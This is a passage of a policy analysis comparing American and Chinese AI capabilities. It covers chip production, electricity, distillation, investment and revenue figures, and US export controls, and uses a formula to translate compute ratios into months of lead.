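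Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, and could reduce Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Meanwhile, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a production gap of about 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

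These estimates leave out Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers, and they count only calculations per second. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well chips at opposite ends of such a system communicate. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but had to go back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring to train on Western chips for some years.

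80,000 Hours quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warning that China is "just nanoseconds behind". Huang wants permission to sell China more chips, but the production figures do not support his claim. They also show why export licences matter so much. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule allowing H200 sales could let in up to a million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that would be more compute than Huawei will produce in 2026.

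### Electricity

China is ahead in electricity. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* lists spare grid capacity among the country's advantages, together with the political will to build data centres quickly. American developers have more trouble getting permits and power.

But AI can make little use of power without chips. The Decoder reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, Huawei's output for 2026 would need about 0.6 gigawatts. Even if its chips used three times as much electricity per calculation, they would need less than 2 gigawatts, under a fifth of what the world's AI chips already draw. Nvidia's output would need about 15 gigawatts, though somewhat less if we account for newer chips being more efficient.

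Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips at a tolerable cost. The shortage of electricity is a bigger problem for the United States, because most of the chips are going there. If American companies receive chips faster than they can connect them, America's lead in working compute will be smaller than its lead in chips delivered. China's electricity surplus would help it much more if it solved its problems with memory and lithography.

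### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and both use the same algorithms. Suppose also that effective compute grows by a factor of G each year on both sides. After T years the follower's effective compute is G^T times what it was. The follower reaches the leader's present level when G^T equals R, which gives

T = ln(R) / ln(G)

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple what developers get out of it each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year (G = 15). A sixteenfold advantage in compute then gives a lead of T = ln 16 / ln 15 = 2.77 / 2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months.

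Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, very large differences in compute produce modest differences in time. At this growth rate, each doubling of the ratio adds only three months. Halving the number of chips Chinese laboratories can get, for example, could raise the ratio from 16:1 to 32:1, which would lengthen the lead from 12 months to 15. Tighter export controls may therefore add less to the lead than their supporters hope, but the United States could also sell a fair number of chips to China and lose only a few months.

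The lead in months depends as much on the growth rate as on the compute ratio. The table gives the lead for three growth rates. The slowest combines compute growth of 2.5 times a year with the same threefold gain from algorithms. The fastest combines fivefold compute growth with a twentyfold gain from algorithms.

| Compute ratio | Growth of 7.5× a year | Growth of 15× a year | Growth of 100× a year |
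|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 7 to 1 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 to 1 | 16.5 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| 50 to 1 | 23.3 | 17.3 | 10.2 |

Measurements of the world's compute support the slower growth rates. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Stanford HAI finds that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the world is, so they could sustain fivefold annual growth for a while, but not once they use most of the world's chips.

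The twentyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis scores to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. A weighted average of the results gives a 60-fold fall per year, and the median gives 16-fold. The author expects a fall of about twentyfold over the next year. This kind of rate suits the formula because the follower is trying to reach a level that someone has already reached. But it probably includes the benefits of distillation, because a later model's score reflects everything its developer learned from earlier models.

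The formula treats growth as equal on both sides. If controls held the follower's compute growth to 2.5 times a year while the leader's stayed at five, today's lead would still be 12 months, because it depends on how fast the leader grew in the past. But the follower would need 16 to 17 months to reach today's frontier, and the lead would keep lengthening. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories has not changed much so far, and that this is why the gap in capabilities has stayed roughly constant.

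Slower progress makes the same compute advantage look larger when it is measured in months. If growth in effective compute fell from 15 times to 7.5 times a year, a 12-month lead would become a lead of 16 or 17 months, although the leader would still have sixteen times as much effective compute.

### Why the observed lead is shorter

IFP estimates that the sixteen-to-one compute ratio alone should put Chinese laboratories about 13 months behind, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The formula gives the same answer if effective compute grows about 13 times a year. The measured gap is only six or seven months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates brings Chinese laboratories about 6.5 months closer.

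80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison follows from the formula, because halving the lead means reducing the ratio to its square root, from 16 to 4.

ChinaTalk says IFP calibrated its estimate on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The largest distilled model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62.1%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8%. Epoch AI examined the same experiments and found that distillation saved several times the compute on GPQA but hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test, so the estimated saving depends largely on the test. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls "weak", is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several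 times over without closing it. That is consistent with IFP's fourfold figure, but the two estimates are not independent because they share some evidence.

Other authors disagree about how much distillation matters. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the Chinese lag could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which is close to IFP's view. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting, which covers more than distillation, gains China somewhat more than 6.5 months. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says the effect of distillation is oversold. He accepts that training on frontier models' outputs is a very good way to get a model started on reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress.

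The estimate that distillation explains 6.5 months is weak mainly because it depends so heavily on the predicted lag of 13 months. With the national compute ratio of seven to one and growth of 15 times a year, the formula predicts a lag of 8.6 months, which leaves less than two for distillation to explain. With a ratio of sixteen to one and MIRI's faster catch-up rate, it predicts about seven months, which is the observed gap. The measured gap is also uncertain. Adding ChinaTalk's two-month allowance for unreleased models raises it to about nine months, which leaves only four of the predicted 13 to explain.

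IFP is right to compare laboratories, so there probably is a shortfall that compute can't account for. A range of four to seven months is about as precise as the evidence allows, and it should cover every way of learning from the leader, including distillation. Chinese laboratories would still be making most of their progress with their own chips and researchers. But the range is too wide for us to predict reliably what would happen if American companies stopped distillation altogether.

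### Experiments, users and agents

Epoch AI finds that most of the compute a laboratory needs goes to experiments rather than the finished model's training run, because researchers have to train many trial models to learn which methods keep working at a larger scale. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy American methods.

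American companies now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training rewards the attempts that work. Most attempts fail, but the developer still pays for them. A follower that distills the model can train on only the successful attempts, so distillation now saves more than it did when training consisted mostly of imitating text from the internet.

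Serving users also takes chips, and this is where Chinese companies have felt the shortage most directly. Mint reports that Moonshot had to apologize for Kimi K2's slowness within days of its launch in July 2025, and that DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same trouble. Releasing the weights is partly a way around this, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips, including chips that a Chinese company could not buy. A laboratory that would otherwise use half its chips to serve customers could double its research compute this way, which equals about three months under the formula, but other companies would collect the revenue.

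A country with seven times the compute can run seven times as many copies of the same model, even though its lead is under nine months, because only the lead grows with the logarithm of compute. The number of copies matters more as *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on their own, take over paid work. Compute therefore matters on the deployment view too, since wide use of AI needs chips even if the models are free.

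H100-equivalents are a poor measure of the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for calculation grew 2.6 times. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on raw compute, but it would still be far behind. With Chinese memory alone, it would ship about 3.2% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028, compared with 1% as much raw compute.

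### Can efficiency replace chips?

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 convinced many people that clever engineering could make up for a lack of chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, a similar model. Stanford HAI gives a more extreme example in OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But OLMo is American, and so is much other work on efficiency.

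A common argument is that a better algorithm helps every laboratory that uses it, and helps those with more compute the most. If one laboratory has 1,600 chips and another has 100, a method that doubles the value of each chip gives them the equivalent of 3,200 and 200, so the ratio is still sixteen to one. The laboratory with fewer chips narrows the gap only while it alone has the method. A secret threefold improvement would cut the ratio to a little over five to one and the lead from 12 months to about seven. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and release their models, so American laboratories can soon adopt the methods.

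Epoch AI thinks richer laboratories are more likely to find new methods first, even after considering that scarcity might make Chinese laboratories more inventive and that a company can take more risks when its training runs are cheaper. Richer laboratories can run more experiments, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), save more compute the larger the model is. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from OpenAI and Google, which supports Epoch AI's view.

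American methods also leak to China. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But a laboratory that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would use that time to move ahead. The formula assumes that both countries use the same algorithms, so it would understate the American lead if American laboratories kept their methods secret more successfully. A secret improvement that doubled the value of their chips would add three months to the lead.

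Efficiency gains are a better substitute for chips when the goal is fixed. MIRI's median estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold in a year. If so, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in a year without buying more chips. That may be soon enough for a hospital or factory that needs only today's level of ability.

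## What investment and revenue figures show

Investment figures should indicate where the chips will be in a year or two, because companies have to pay for compute. The most quoted comparison is of private investment. In 2025 investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). This comparison greatly understates China's spending on AI, because most of that spending does not come from private investors.

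### What the 23-to-one ratio leaves out

Some of the money missing from China's total comes from the state. Stanford HAI estimates that government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of under $8 billion a year. Adding that average to China's 2025 total would cut the ratio from 23:1 to 14:1. The funds have probably spent faster in recent years, but adding three times the average would still leave the ratio at 8:1.

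Larger figures for state funding need to be read carefully. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the guidance funds' committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), but that covers two decades and many industries, including electric cars and telecoms. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a five-year, 2 trillion yuan plan for data centres. Trivium China (2026) notes that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, and that it amounts to about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the largest American cloud companies will spend in 2026.

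The bigger omission is established companies' own spending. When Alibaba builds a data centre to run its own models, no outside investor puts money into an AI company, so the count excludes it. The count also excludes Google's data centres, but the American advantage in this kind of spending is much smaller than 23 to one.

The same budget also buys different amounts of labor and compute in China and the United States. Chinese laboratories pay their researchers less but often pay far more for chips. Sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace have asked nearly $3 million for an Nvidia B300 server, about eight times the American price, according to a New York Times report summarized in *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

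### Capital spending in 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, the research firm Rhodium Group expects AI capex by China's main cloud, telecom and AI companies to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and to reach $193 billion in 2027. It puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion, just under six times the Chinese total for 2026.

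An earlier Rhodium estimate, quoted in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), put American companies' investment in 2025 at about ten times that of Chinese companies. The two Rhodium estimates must cover different things, so comparing them does not show that China nearly halved the gap in a year. Ten times Rhodium's implied Chinese figure for 2025 is almost $700 billion, which would mean that American spending grew by less than 20% in 2026. But the investment bank Jefferies found that capex at the three biggest American cloud businesses grew 76% over the four quarters to June, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

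A single quarter's figures can also be misleading. According to Jefferies, capex at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rose 105% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 88% at their American counterparts, but the Chinese companies' capex rose only 30% over four quarters.

Chinese capex is also a poor guide to how much companies want to spend. According to Rhodium, Tencent's capex trended lower in 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that chip supplies then improved, and that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

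### Does the spending gap show waste?

The Next Web reported that China had nearly closed the gap in model performance with the United States, to 2.7%, "despite" the United States spending 23 times as much. This suggests that American investors are wasting their money. That conclusion assumes that the investment figures show what each country spent on its models, that the score gap shows what the extra spending achieved, and that the United States could have had the same results for what China spent.

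The $285.9 billion invested doesn't show what a frontier model costs, because it went to AI companies of all kinds, most of which don't train one. Companies that train frontier models also need chips to serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Serving customers brings in revenue but doesn't raise the model's test scores. The 2.7% figure is also a poor measure of what the money bought, because it depends on the arbitrary starting point of Arena's ratings. A lead of six or seven months is a fairer description.

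Followers also pay less than leaders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's median estimate was that the compute needed for a given score falls 16-fold a year. If that is right, a laboratory that reaches the score seven months late needs only a fifth as much compute. The leader couldn't have had this discount, because it depends on somebody else going first, so we should expect a large spending gap even if the leader wastes nothing. The discount may be shrinking. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao quotes a Chinese commentator who argues that American measures against distillation are forcing Chinese companies to pay for more data collection and experiments themselves.

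Still, much American spending probably does little to advance the frontier. Meta alone plans capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Rhodium expects the whole Chinese industry to spend about as much, yet the best American models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because lead time grows only with the logarithm of compute, each extra month of lead costs more than the last. Whether the extra months are worth it depends on what a country can do with them, which neither spending figures nor scores measure.

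### Who earns what

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. Rhodium's figure for all Chinese models is about $10.7 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *China’s AI financing gap*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* likewise finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

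The most reliable of these figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* summarizes the prospectus, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* adds a later number that was not in it.

| Revenue | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, for which US rules require an audit |
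| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | In the prospectus; half-year figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Unaudited; reportedly told to prospective investors |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | $105 billion a year | Unaudited; compiled by Epoch AI |
| All Chinese models, 2026 | $10.7 billion a year | Unaudited; Rhodium's estimate |

The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly from a $72.4 billion accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million, and in the second quarter the company made its first operating profit.

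Chinese AI developers have many users, but few of them pay. Lianhe Zaobao cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, with 419 million monthly users, brought in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026. That is less than one yuan per user a year. In a survey by Tencent's research institute, only 9.8% of Chinese AI users had ever paid for an AI tool.

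Open weights make it even harder for developers to charge for their models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 Flash in August with a two-week half-price offer, but by November about 20 other companies were selling access to the same model for less than Z.ai. DeepSeek began limiting use in November because it was short of compute, and some users begged the company on its social media page to charge them.

Jefferies thinks American cloud companies may be taking a greater risk than their Chinese competitors. The American companies have to recover their spending mostly by selling cloud services, whereas Tencent and Alibaba can also use AI to sell more advertising and goods. Rhodium is less optimistic about those sales because they depend on Chinese households, whose spending is growing more slowly.

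Forecasts of when Chinese developers will turn a profit are vague. Zhipu (Z.ai) lost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and MiniMax lost $358 million. Alibaba aims to reach $100 billion in external cloud revenue by 2030, but that target doesn't cover profit. Bian Fengwei of Aijian Securities told City News Service that there was light at the end of the tunnel but "nobody knows just how long that tunnel will be".

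### How revenue becomes compute

A developer can spend its revenue on chips and use its growing sales to persuade investors and cloud companies to provide much more money. Anthropic has done both. Its compute and infrastructure costs equaled 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. It has also committed to paying at least $265.6 billion for computing through June 2030, according to IBTimes UK. Other reports give higher totals, such as $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and $518 billion from AI Central, which includes contracts running as late as 2036.

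Even the lowest figure is about $66 billion a year, almost exactly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The company can afford these contracts comfortably only if its revenue keeps growing, although it could also draw on the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it had in June.

A tenfold advantage in revenue would not by itself lengthen the American lead. If developers in both countries had no other money, spent the same share of revenue on compute and paid the same prices, the compute ratio would move towards ten to one. That is lower than the sixteen to one that the Institute for Progress estimates for the top laboratories today, so much of the American advantage in compute comes from outside capital. Revenue would increase that advantage only if American sales kept growing faster than Chinese sales, and doubling the compute ratio would add only about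 three months to the lead at the growth rates used earlier.

### If American valuations fall

American AI shares fell in autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November, raising a record $93.5 billion, and that they were trading below that price within a week. The company was still worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, so its shares could fall much further. AI Central, citing the Financial Times, says that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, though *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) still gave the higher figure in mid-November.

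Existing chips would remain in place after a crash, but new ones would be harder to pay for. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had $191 billion in free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) in 2025, but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They raised $163 billion in net new debt in those six months. If lenders lost confidence, construction could slow quickly.

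Suppose American laboratories' compute then grew 2.5-fold for a year instead of fivefold, while Chinese laboratories' compute kept growing fivefold. A sixteenfold American advantage would shrink to eightfold. If better algorithms tripled the value of compute each year on both sides, the lead would eventually fall from 12 months to about nine once American growth recovered. But the measured lead would hardly change during the first year, because Chinese laboratories would still be catching up with American progress from before the crash.

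Both countries would more likely slow down. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between late July and November, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have dropped to about a tenth of their peaks. Chinese AI companies rely heavily on selling shares and on bank loans, so Rhodium thinks their expansion depends on the stock market. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had negative free cash flow in the first half of 2026. If compute growth slowed equally in both countries, the American lead, measured in months, would get longer.

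The Chinese state could change this. A Chinese author quoted in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* argues that policy banks and guidance funds can supply the "patient capital" that AI needs and markets will not provide. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support. Rhodium, however, expects state money to go mainly to chips rather than frontier laboratories. A crash would probably shorten the American lead by a few months at most, unless Beijing greatly increased funding for its laboratories while American ones were short of money.

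### When money predicts a lead

Much of the money in these statistics pays for the same chips. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. If Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic could spend the money on Google's computing power, and Google could then spend it on chips. Private investment, cloud revenue and capital spending would each rise by $10 billion, but Google would have bought only $10 billion worth of chips. Once those chips are running, the compute count includes them, so citing the investment as a further American advantage counts them twice.

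Capex plans and signed contracts are more informative because they concern chips not yet installed. In the United States, where companies can usually buy the chips they can pay for, they are a reasonable guide to compute a year or two ahead. They are a worse guide in China. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, but after new American restrictions it is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Those suppliers are already struggling to meet demand.

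Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip controls in the long run. The two are hard to separate for now. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that his company "simply can't afford to train the largest models", according to a leaked transcript, but Chinese companies pay so much for chips partly because chips are scarce. Funding would be a better predictor of Chinese progress if China could make enough chips of its own. State investment in chip factories may do more to make that possible than investors' funding of Chinese AI laboratories.

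## Will the American lead last?

American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so anyone who expects a much longer or shorter lead has to explain what will change. Washington is trying to cut Chinese laboratories off from American models and chips, which would lengthen the lead if it worked. American laboratories are also using AI to do more of their own research, which could help whoever is ahead. We can use the compute formula to estimate several of these effects in months, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

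### Learning from American models

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI) accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes them as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies traced the activity to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They said the companies got around access restrictions in several ways, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

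American companies had already made similar claims. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that three Chinese laboratories had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. 80,000 Hours cites a much bigger accusation, that Alibaba alone exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude in three months. These figures come from an interested party, and the number of messages is a poor measure of how much the laboratories learned.

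China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusation baseless, but it did not deny that Chinese companies distill American models. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere and said American companies "extensively distill Chinese models" themselves, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness, though she said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The two governments seem to disagree less about whether distillation happens than about whether Chinese companies accessed the American models legitimately.

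A developer that distills a stronger model gets examples of good answers, and sometimes of the reasoning behind them. It does not get the model's parameters, the methods used to train it or the chips needed to serve it, and it can't copy a model that an American company has not released. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled models can appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Distillation could therefore explain CAISI's finding that Chinese models do worse on private tests than on public ones, but so could training aimed at the public tests.

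The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The word "never" is too strong. Copying alone can't take a follower past the leader, but a laboratory can use distillation to reach a given level with less computing power and use the chips this frees up for original research.

Stopping distillation completely might add four to seven months to the lead, but nobody has shown how to do that. A House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their rules. Measures that removed half the benefit of distillation would add two to three and a half months.

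### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Those rules covered chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density (computing power relative to a chip's size) and required licences for exports to more countries from which chips might be passed on to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the changes.

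In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave close allies nearly free access, gave arms-embargoed countries none, and capped the total for every other country, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had already required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but lifted that restriction in July. In August Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

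A September 2025 rule extended American blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed one. BIS suspended it for a year about six weeks later, following trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The decision to allow H200 sales came the next month. Today's lead therefore reflects controls that the government repeatedly loosened and tightened, and we can't use it to judge how well strict, stable controls would work.

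Until November 2026, US export rules covered selling chips but generally not renting them out. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access. The bill then stalled in the Senate.

A scandal then increased the pressure on the administration to act. The New York Times reported in late October that American officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Investigators already suspected Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, of smuggling. Huang admitted an affair with her but said he did not believe she was a spy. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026),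 he resigned and got the job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

On 16 November BIS issued a rule on rented compute. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain one.

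The rule restricts rental indirectly, by controlling the chips, whereas the stalled bill would let the Commerce Department license rentals directly. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will review applications case by case, so the department could still approve large deals. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay under it by renting small clusters in unlinked data centres. These would be little use for a big training run but good enough for serving customers.

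Officials also disagree about who let the earlier gaps persist. Banyan Hill, citing Axios, says Trump had approved tougher restrictions on suspected diversion three times in 2026 and that officials accused the Commerce Department of holding them up. The department says it followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case, and it added the company to its export blacklist on 23 November. Leaders of both parties in the House now want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have stopped exports of certain top-end chips to China, but the House had passed its version without such a ban (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

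### How American chips reach Chinese developers

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. It used two methods. Adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, gave about 530,000. Multiplying the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells gave about 700,000.

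The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of which seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Prosecutors have not proved most of these allegations in court.

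China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from sources other than smuggling. Without the smuggled chips, the American lead would be about two months longer, assuming Chinese labs lost the same share of compute as China as a whole. Across Epoch AI's range, the lead would be between one month and just under four months longer.

Enforcement seems to work at least some of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported that Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. 80,000 Hours says that China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Part of that trade may have moved to other routes, and Chinese customers can still use servers that stay in Malaysia.

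Rental is the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models there. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was checking whether anyone had broken its laws.

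At the usual eight chips per server, those engineers had around 2,400 chips, over three times the new threshold, so the November rule would cover a similar deal today. There is no good public estimate of how much compute Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If they rented half of the compute they use, losing it would add three months to the American lead.

Licensed chip sales to China have mattered much less than one would expect from the debate about them. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped. Beijing had told Chinese companies to hold off to protect the country's chipmakers, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, and each had been about as fast as an H100, they would have increased China's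 stock at the end of 2025 by over 40% and shortened the American lead by a month and a half.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own chip industry, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, which gives those companies more money to spend on better chips and more customers to find faults in their software. Investors seem to believe this. Shares in the chip designer Moore Threads rose 500% when it went public in December 2025, and Cambricon's had risen 144% over the previous year.

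Nvidia would profit from the sales, but its argument still deserves an answer. Anthropic replies that China's main chip programmes began years before the controls and still have not closed the gap. Its stronger evidence comes from an unnamed executive at a Chinese cloud company, who said American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. However, the executive is hardly neutral either, since he or she presumably wants to buy chips.

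Beijing's conduct is better evidence than either company's argument. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, and of the H200 in 2026, Beijing restricted the imports. Chinese chipmakers would therefore have had a partly protected home market whatever Washington did. They also currently have more orders than they can fill, because they lack advanced machines and memory.

"We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China. They won't accept that," Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). If he's right, the United States can keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia only by selling them chips good enough to narrow America's lead.

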